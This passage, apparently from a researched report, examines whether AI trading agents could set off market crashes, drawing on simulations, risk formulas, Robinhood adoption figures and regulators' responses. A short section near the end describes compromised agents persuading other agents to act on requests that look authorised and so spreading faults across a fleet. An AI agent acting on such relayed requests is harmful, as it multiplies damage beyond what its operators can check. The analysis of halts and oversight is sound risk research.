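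*Average deepest fall in price.*

The exchange-style pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. It starts only when the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average and the band fell with the price. A steady fall from $100 to $92 in that time lowers the average to $96.80 and the bottom of the band to $91.96, just below the price. The pause did start in the outside crash, which was faster, and there it removed about half the damage the agents added.

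The agents' own halt worked better because it responded to a much smaller fall, before most of the orders had gone through. This sensitivity also caused false alarms. With no shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still kept the falls within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

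How an agent responds to reaching its loss limit matters just as much. When the researchers replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss order, which sells the shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, as in a liquidation cascade. An agent that stops trading at its limit leaves its owner exposed to a further fall but doesn't add to it.

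A halt could trap investors in a stock whose value has fallen, so the researchers also tested a case where the bad news was true. When the stock's value dropped by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of it. This is encouraging, but the simulated value traders always know what the stock is worth, while real buyers may stay away until they can tell whether the news is true.

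Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading systems. Code had been released for seven of them, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Developers would have to add these limits themselves.

### Would different models and timing have prevented the crash?

Variety raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but most kinds of variety did not prevent one.

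| Setting | Runs that crash with 200 agents | Runs that crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor types, such as saver or day trader | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

*Share of false-headline runs in which the price fell by at least 5%. All rows use DeepSeek's decisions except the one with mixed models.*

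Mixing the models made almost no difference, because all three sold in response to the headline. Telling agents what kind of investor they worked for helped more, since some then held their shares. Varying the length of the decision cycle helped most, though 600 agents with varied cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Faster decisions made crashes worse, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash to 35.9% when they decided every minute instead of every four minutes.

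The three models differed more when Wang and Saxena showed them real hoaxes from the past, including a 2013 tweet from a news agency's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always explaining that the news needed confirmation. In a market of Luna agents, these two hoaxes had no effect. Luna's caution depended on the story, though, since it had sold in most cases on the unsourced report about the company's accounts.

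### AI advisers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) studies a slower kind of joint selling, in which AI advisers manage savings for many clients. The simulation uses 20 large American stocks, with price movements drawn from 33 years of real returns. Its advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity of their views to match published measurements.

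One of those measurements is the correlation of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variance in an adviser's views comes from its model and 40% from the client's circumstances. Providers' measured shares of chatbot use imply a 66% chance that two randomly chosen users rely on the same provider. With these figures, even millions of advisers have views as diverse as those of about two independent investors:

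1 ÷ (0.60 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)) = 2.0

Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would reduce the 0.66 to zero and raise the result only to 3.5.

The large falls came from automatic risk rules. Half of the advisers sold when volatility rose, and 30% halved their clients' investments after a loss of more than 15%. The advisers applied these rules daily and traded immediately, so many sold together. Similar views did not cause market-wide selling, because an adviser whose view of one stock improves usually buys it by selling another, which barely changes the total amount invested.

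Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trades lowered the market over five-day periods. When advisers managed 1% of the market, the fall exceeded 0.62% in only 1% of periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These always-on advisers caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as advisers with identical views that reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

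| Remedy, with advisers managing 5% of the market | Change in the size of these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | No measurable change |
| Twice as much weight on the client's circumstances | 6% larger |
| Strong random variation in each adviser's views | 12% larger |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit on advisers' total daily trading after heavy selling or buying | 35% smaller |
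| Different risk rules for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Spread trades, a trading limit and different risk rules together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients and reduced the falls by at least 59% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The trading limit took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures.

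Having several providers did help when only one made a mistake. Kohli gave the advisers on one provider's model a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell 1.05% if 80% of advisers used that provider, 0.67% if 40% did, and 0.19% if 10% did. When the same false view reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3% however many providers there were. Ross and colleagues' advice against relying on more providers therefore applies to errors that models share, not to a fault at one company.

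Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers managing 10% of the market. They would have deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedies. In 2008 the market's low point would have been slightly higher, because the advisers sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

The main finding depends heavily on how Kohli built the advisers. Their views usually differ from stock to stock, while their risk rules apply to everything at once, so the risk rules were always likely to cause the market-wide selling. A language model that read alarming news might decide to sell all its shares even without a risk rule. In the simulation, this happens only when Kohli deliberately introduces a false view. Kohli acknowledges that real models may also become correlated in ways the simulation leaves out, such as by searching the same sources.

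### Studies that found calmer or more varied behaviour

Several experiments found that AI agents copy one another less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used AI agents to repeat a laboratory experiment in which finance professionals traded an asset. Each trader received a private hint, correct 70% of the time, about the asset's value and could see what others had done. Traders were herding if they followed the majority regardless of their hint.

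The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions when they could not be sure the asset's value had changed. The AI agents, which used four language models from 2025 or earlier, never herded. They followed their own hint in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored useful information. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. The agent considered only that its hint was 70% accurate, so it valued the asset at 70 if the hint was favorable and 30 if it was unfavorable. If it had also considered the earlier trades, those values would have been 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was the better choice either way. When Hansen and Lee prompted the agents to make the most profitable decision, they herded in 47% of decisions. More capable models may herd without such a prompt.

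The experiment also gave each agent a separate hint. Agents that apply the same rule to different hints make different trades. If they had all received the same hint, applying the same rule would have led nearly all of them to buy or sell together. Hansen and Lee's results are therefore compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, who gave every model the same information.

The models did share one odd weakness, a sensitivity to colour. They followed the hint in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what the hint implied.

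*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI agents usually kept prices near the asset's true value in a type of experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The agents' final results varied less than people's, which the paper interprets as less variety in strategy. By contrast, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled less reliably at the competitive level among AI agents than among people in auctions where buyers and sellers both make offers.

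Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models through an experiment in which six participants repeatedly forecast an asset's price. The average forecast then helped determine the actual price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value the dividend justifies. If everyone forecasts 120, the price is about 117, so the optimistic forecast nearly comes true.

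When all six participants used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles and ten did not. Three of those ten kept the price at or very near 60. Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. When the researchers combined six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. Mistakes the agents shared still made up 41% of their squared forecasting error.

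The steadier models had adapted to the others. In a market with five trend-followers, Gemini 3 Flash first forecast 60, then began predicting what the other participants would do. It earned more than they did and made prices more volatile. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and made prices less volatile. Testing a model alone, or only with copies of itself, would not have revealed either effect.

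### How far simulated markets can be trusted

In most of these experiments, the agents varied less than agents in real use would. They traded a single asset, started with the same holdings and received nearly identical instructions. In some experiments, all the agents acted in the same round. Wang and Saxena's agents started at different times but shared a four-minute cycle, which was based on the measured speed of one published trading system. With 400 agents, varying that cycle reduced crashes more than any other change, so a crash in real use probably requires more agents than one in their original setup.

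One possible weakness is that most runs relied on a table of measured decisions, so the models never received the prices that their own sales produced. In a smaller test to check this, Luna made each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, as it had with the table.

The number of agents needed also grows with the size of the market. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them. But those 1,500 would all have to hold the same stock, read the same headline and sell everything within minutes. Accounts spread over thousands of stocks would rarely do this, except perhaps with the most popular stocks.

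Fewer different models are in use. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood's customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their agents may still have different instructions and information, and the experiments suggest that those differences matter at least as much as the choice of model.

All the models tested are smaller or older than the strongest ones available. If correlation rises with capability, newer models may agree more closely. But they may also be better at recognising a false report, as Luna was with two of the hoaxes. The published experiments can't show which effect is larger. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls joint selling by similar agents "mechanistically plausible" and treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses.

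No published account attributes a market crash to AI agents. The Nasdaq index fell 5.28% on 20 November 2026 (AFP, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026), but *The AI boom had a really bad week* (Nam, 2026) links the sell-off to fears about investments in AI companies, not to trading by AI agents. Officials describe a crash caused by agents as a future risk. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in November (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

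The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because these agents have been widely available for only a few months. A case would also be hard to recognise. Kohli notes that data on agents' trading do not yet exist at scale, and ordinary trading records, like the public ledger, don't show which orders AI agents placed.

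## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

The lesson about shared weak points carries over to AI agents almost unchanged, because a fault in one model, provider or information source can stop or mislead thousands of them at once. The lesson about cascades carries over only in part. Liquidations set off further liquidations because leveraged loans depend on the same price, and most AI agents have neither leverage nor a common price. Controls that act from outside the program are useful in both settings, but they can't help once an agent has done something irreversible.

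### What connects the programs

When the price of ether falls, the health factor of every loan backed by ether falls too, whatever the borrower thinks of the price. No comparable link connects all AI agents, since even two agents running on the same model may be doing unrelated work, such as trading shares and repairing software.

| | Liquidation bots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What connects them | One price enters every health factor | A model, a provider, documents or messages, depending on the agents |
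| Leverage | Part of every loan they act on | Usually none, unless the owner's account allows it |
| What outsiders can see | Loans, collateral and liquidation prices | Very little, since instructions and logs are private |
| How they decide | Fixed rules | A model that can weigh context, refuse or change its mind |
| What they can damage | Money | Money, but also data, privacy and people's health |

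Cascades depend most on leverage. The branching ratio is zero when no lender or exchange can force a sale. An agent that invests only its owner's money can hold its shares through any fall, so it sells only when it decides to. Agents may still decide to sell because the price has dropped, as some did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. If the owner adds a stop-loss order, the sale becomes automatic again.

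The public ledger lets researchers estimate how much collateral a given price fall would put on sale. Outsiders cannot make that estimate for AI agents, and an agent may not have a fixed selling price.

Aave's token holders could consider refunding the borrowers who lost 512 ETH in March 2026 because the ledger recorded each loss in money. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain why compensation has limits as a defence when AI agents fail. Their paper is preliminary, and the two Federal Reserve researchers wrote it in their own names. A bank's capital absorbs financial losses, but no reserve of money can restore a patient's health after a harmful recommendation or make leaked records private again.

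Engineers can reverse many of a coding agent's mistakes by restoring the previous version, which is easier than recovering collateral from an anonymous liquidator. How easily harm can be reversed therefore depends more on the type of harm than on whether a bot or an AI agent caused it.

### A shared model in place of shared collateral

For AI agents, the closest counterpart to shared collateral is a shared model, or the company that supplies it. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of software agents that all run on one model and can all change and release code. A bad update to the model would impair all the agents' judgement at once. In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, a false view confined to one provider did far more damage when 80% of advisers used that provider than when 10% did.

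Sharing a model links agents less closely than sharing collateral does. A fall in a token's price hurts everyone who holds it, while a shared model only gives agents a common tendency, and they may be doing unrelated work with different information. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, agents that followed the same rule made different trades because each had its own hint.

Using several models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies departed from a simple trading rule in similar ways. The parallel with collateral is therefore closest for outages and faulty updates, which affect all of a provider's customers whatever their agents are doing. It is weaker for errors of judgement, which may not affect agents with other tasks but may well appear in other companies' models.

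### Why more agents do not dilute a common shock

Nagaraj and Lee put the case against relying on numbers into a simple formula. Each agent's harm in a given period has two parts:

harm to one agent = effect of a common shock + harm from its own separate accidents

In their example, the shock has a 3% chance of happening each period. When it happens, it causes the average agent 1 unit of harm. Separate accidents add an average of 0.15 units, so the expected harm is 0.03 × 1 + 0.15, or 0.18 units.

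To measure the risk of rare disasters, the paper uses expected shortfall, the average harm across the worst outcomes, here the worst 5% of periods. In a very large fleet (the paper's word for a group of agents), the separate accidents average out to almost exactly 0.15 per agent every time. The worst 5% of periods then consist of the 3% with a shock and another 2% without one:

expected shortfall = (0.03 × 1.15 + 0.02 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05 = 0.75

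That is about four times the expected harm, and adding agents doesn't lower it. The researchers' simulation gave 0.752 with 2,048 agents. Without the common shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added.

In general, as long as the shock is rarer than the share of outcomes counted as the worst:

floor = size of shock × probability of shock ÷ share of worst outcomes + average separate harm

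The same reasoning explained why ten liquidators gave MakerDAO's kind of auction little more protection than four when congestion could stop them all. Both conclusions follow from assuming that the shock reaches the average participant at full strength, no matter how many participants there are. The mathematics shows how much such a shock would matter, but not whether any real model has one.

Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numbers are illustrative and that estimating real ones is the central open problem, so the figures of 3% and 0.75 are not forecasts. A shock with a probability of 0.1% would add only 0.02 to the floor rather than 0.6.

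The formula also doesn't specify where the shock comes from. The paper's main recommendation is to limit dependence on any single foundation model (a general-purpose model that many products build on) before problems occur. That would help against a faulty model update, but much less against a false report that every agent reads. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, mixing three models barely changed how often such a report caused a crash.

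### When agents respond to one another

The paper then lets agents react to their peers. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fixed fraction of the average harm among the others, for instance because it copies their actions. The average for the whole fleet becomes:

average harm = average harm without interaction ÷ (1 − fraction)

This has the same form as the formula for total forced selling, with the fraction in place of the branching ratio. At a fraction of 0.5, interaction doubles both the average harm and the floor. Without a common shock, though, a constant fraction adds no rare disasters in a large fleet, because the separate accidents average out before the interaction multiplies them.

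Rare disasters return if agents rely on one another more under stress. In another of the paper's examples, the agents share no model, prompt or tool. The fraction is 0.1 in normal periods but 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Expected shortfall is then 0.29, against an average of 0.17. The agents already use different models, so diversifying models wouldn't lower it.

Splitting the fleet into groups that face separate conditions would help, but about a fifth of the excess would remain even with 16 groups, and a market-wide panic would still reach every group. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that reliance rises under stress. They suggest testing this by repeating Hansen and Lee's experiment with tighter deadlines or conflicting hints.

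A separate part of the theory covers faults that spread from agent to agent. Here the branching ratio counts agents instead of dollars, and is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If the ratio is below 1, an outbreak stays small. If it is 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 5% of the fleet.

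Unlike liquidation bots, AI agents can also persuade one another. A compromised agent may send another agent a request that looks authorised, and the second agent may carry it out using its own legitimate permissions. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 more through such requests, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical connections would consider the fleet safe, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 1 for large outbreaks.

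That result depends on what a persuaded agent passes on. The sum of 1.2 applies if the agent spreads both the request and the technical fault. If it can spread only the request, the larger of the two ratios, 0.8, decides the outcome, and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think the first assumption usually fits agents that write to a shared workspace, but they offer no measurements.

The record of liquidations offers little evidence about several dangers, including persuasion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Two of them, network effects and destabilising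 dynamics, cover most of what happens in a liquidation cascade. Others, such as the difficulty of making credible commitments, concern agents that bargain with one another, which liquidation bots don't do.

### Shared information in place of a shared price

AI agents rely on search results, data feeds and stored notes in the way a lender relies on an oracle. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena, agents that traded sensibly on good information did great damage when they all received the same false information.

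Some real agents already share many data sources. The American broker Robinhood lets customers build trading agents inside its app. According to *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026), every such agent can by default use the same dozens of market data sources. Customers can add paid tools from 11 other companies, including one that tracks social media discussion of thousands of stocks. An error in one of these widely used sources could reach many agents, much as Pragma's errors could reach several lenders on Starknet, although wide use is no proof that the sources are unreliable.

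An AI agent has a defence that a smart contract lacks, because it can doubt what it reads. Aave's software had to apply the capped price of wstETH, even though it had access to the correct exchange rate. An AI agent could have noticed that the two differed. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the model Luna held its shares through nearly all the past hoaxes for similar reasons.

This is the best reason to expect AI agents to do better than bots, but it isn't dependable. Luna usually sold on the unsourced report about a company's accounts. Asking for a second source also only helps if that source is independent, and the duplicate wrong prices in YieldBlox's feed were not.

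Errors in shared memory may last longer than errors in oracle prices. Nagaraj and Lee describe agents that work in a common workspace, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Every agent that later reads a mistaken note there could take it as fact. Oracles replace their prices regularly, and even Bonzo's wrong price lasted only 45 minutes, whereas a false note could remain until somebody finds it. The market simulations didn't include shared memory, so they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

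### Interrupts that do not wait for the model

The AI counterpart of a trading halt is a control that works regardless of what the model does, such as a spending limit or a block on outgoing orders. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic halt prevented most of the fall after the false headline. Such a control can't wait for a person, because liquidations like those at Aave in March 2026 can be over in two minutes.

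Robinhood combines a spending limit with human approval. An agent can use only the money in a dedicated account, and by default its owner must approve each trade. The company also announced Loops, a feature that repeats an instruction around the clock. An owner who wants an agent to trade overnight will have to turn approval off or wake up for each trade. The spending limit is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to be awake.

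Stopping an AI agent can do harm, just as pausing a lender can. An agent stopped halfway through a task may leave a database partly changed, or may have sold one investment without buying its replacement. Designers therefore need to decide in advance which actions an interrupted agent may still complete.

Nagaraj and Lee raise a more basic objection, that interrupts and monitoring can't prevent irreversible harm. In their formula, each agent may take one action that nobody can undo. It does so 1% of the time in ordinary periods and 50% of the time during a common shock, so the shock adds 49 percentage points. The chance of a shock is again 3%, and the worst 5% of periods again define expected shortfall:

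floor = 0.01 + 0.49 × exposed share of agents × (1 − prevention) × 0.03 ÷ 0.05

| Measure | Floor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Any amount of review after the action | 0.304 |
| Prevention that removes half of the extra risk | 0.157 |
| Only half of the agents exposed to the shock | 0.157 |
| Both of the last two | 0.084 |

The second row restates the paper's assumption that review happens only after the harmful action and so can't make that action rarer. A later chapter concludes that no way of monitoring agents while they run changes the chance of an irreversible disaster. This conclusion rests on a similar assumption, in effect that monitoring doesn't affect when an agent commits to the action.

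In the paper's medical example, "prevention" also includes requiring a clinician to sign off on a high-risk decision before it takes effect. A check that stops a payment before the money leaves would count too. Releasing a new model to a few agents first reduces the share of agents exposed. Under the theory, human oversight can therefore still be useful, but it must come before the irreversible step.

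Detection can also be useful when each individual harm is permanent, if the harms are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 agents each delete one important file, at different times over an hour. Someone who notices after the first ten deletions can't recover those files but can save the other 990. The formula leaves out this possibility because all the agents act within a single period. Wang and Saxena's halt would have started too late if all the agents' orders had arrived in the same second.

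### How many AI agents are trading

Robinhood has published the clearest figures on trading agents used by ordinary customers. It began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026 and announced agents inside its app on 29 September.

| Date in 2026 | Robinhood's agentic accounts | Compared with the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 | 0.25% of 27.7 million customers |
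| Late September | More than 150,000 | About 0.5% of roughly 29 million customers |
| Late October | More than $250 million held in them | About 0.06% of nearly $400 billion |

The July figures come from The Information. Robinhood gave the October figures on its earnings call, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). If the number of accounts had not grown since September, the average balance would have been about $1,700. The accounts start empty, so customers had deliberately moved this money in. The company said use was accelerating.

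Agents probably make far fewer trades on Robinhood than the nearly 30 million daily transactions Roberts reports. Robinhood's own announcement says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account, and using a tool can mean looking up a price.

The agents may be less varied than the number of accounts suggests. A demonstration that Roberts saw included three models, and Robinhood is offering one of them, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year. This gives customers a reason to pick the same model.

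Leverage could also become more common. Robinhood introduced perpetual futures for American customers during the same period and plans to give agents access to more kinds of asset. If those include perpetual futures, a price fall could force agents' positions to close, and those accounts would lose one of their main differences from DeFi.

Other companies, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents. Professional firms appear more cautious. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. These traders have an interest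 in that forecast, but it fits Breeden's description.

At this size, Robinhood's agents could hardly disturb the American stock market as a whole. They could disrupt trading in a small stock or token sooner, because a few hundred thousand dollars of simultaneous selling can move its price.

### Common outages and true cascades

Some agents in a cascade fail only because others did, whereas each agent in a common outage would fail even if it were the only one. The two can look alike from outside because both produce many failures close together.

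In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Breeden's speech cites the outage as a warning about disruption across many firms. Each computer crashed because it had received the same update, not because other computers had crashed.

AI services have had similar trouble. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to an oversized file in its bot-detection system. People who kept one AI service as a backup for the other could lose both at once, because both companies relied on Cloudflare. An outage like this mostly stops agents from acting. That is serious if they are managing leveraged positions, as MakerDAO's borrowers and liquidators discovered in March 2020, but otherwise it may only delay their work.

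Officials who warn about cascades among AI agents have not pointed to one that has happened. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, warns only that errors in widely used tools could spread at an alarming speed. The lack of examples suggests that no large case had become public by the middle of 2026. It is weak evidence about small ones, which a company could repair without telling anyone.

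Even with good records, a cascade would be hard to prove. Nagaraj and Lee note that the same pattern in aggregate data can come from a hidden common cause, a fault that passes between agents, or agents that copy one another. Garcia Seuma had a similar problem with bitcoin, where a fall on Binance looked like an outside shock to Hyperliquid. For AI agents, the solution would be to deliberately vary which agents can contact one another and compare how often they fail together. A company could do this with its own agents, but a regulator would need many companies to cooperate.

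### What supervisors and legislators have done

The Bank of England has studied the risk more openly than most central banks, but it has not yet made rules for trading agents. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The Bank rejected this in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), which said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk", but that the risk could grow quickly.

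The Bank, the Bundesbank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements are working together on simulated markets populated by AI agents to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. According to Breeden's speech, the work could also test remedies, including agents whose goals take account of financial stability.

The speech also raises the question of whether markets need something like a kill switch, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but it doesn't propose one. A switch that stopped everyone would have the same drawbacks as other market-wide halts, and one that stopped only AI agents would require a way to identify their orders, which ordinary trading records don't provide. Brokers such as Robinhood could more easily stop the agents on their own platforms, because those agents trade from dedicated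 accounts.

Breeden went further, saying that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person involved in every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift towards AI-specific rules after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient. Jakubowski reports that in November the Bank's Jonathan Hall warned of collusion between agents and of a threat to the supply of buyers and sellers, in addition to the usual concern about volatility.

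In Britain, the Treasury can also designate a shared provider as a "critical third party", which puts the services it supplies to financial firms under regulators' oversight. The parliamentary committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. Breeden's April letter said the Treasury had not yet designated any company and was still gathering evidence. Designation would address outages at a provider more directly than it would address the tendency of different models to agree.

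On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC has studied herding among agents with similar training or goals, and whether agents might act on invented or manipulated information. They also asked about limits on position sizes, approval of trades and records of what agents do.

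Before the letter, Atkins had said that companies remain responsible for the tools they deploy, that AI doesn't require an entirely new set of rules, and that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. That last commitment is hard to reconcile with Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation to limit dependence on any single model, since a regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without influencing which models firms choose. The commitment still allows limits on accounts and orders, which the simulations suggest would do more good.

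Responsibility is less clear when a customer's own agent causes a loss. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on advice from a friend or the internet. Foster and Sherman ask whether a broker keeps its usual legal duties in such cases. The answer affects safety as well as compensation, because a broker that bears none of the loss has less reason to pay for better controls.

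FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA recommends that brokers build safeguards, track what agents do and work out where human oversight is needed.

Industry has mostly asked for flexibility. *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) summarises a March meeting of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators. Participants wanted rules based on principles and outcomes, and examiners who encourage innovation. Some also asked regulators to update their expectations about human involvement in agents' decisions. Flexible rules make sense while the technology is changing every few months, but a firm that judges only its own results has little reason to ask how many competitors use the same model or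 data, and usually cannot find out.
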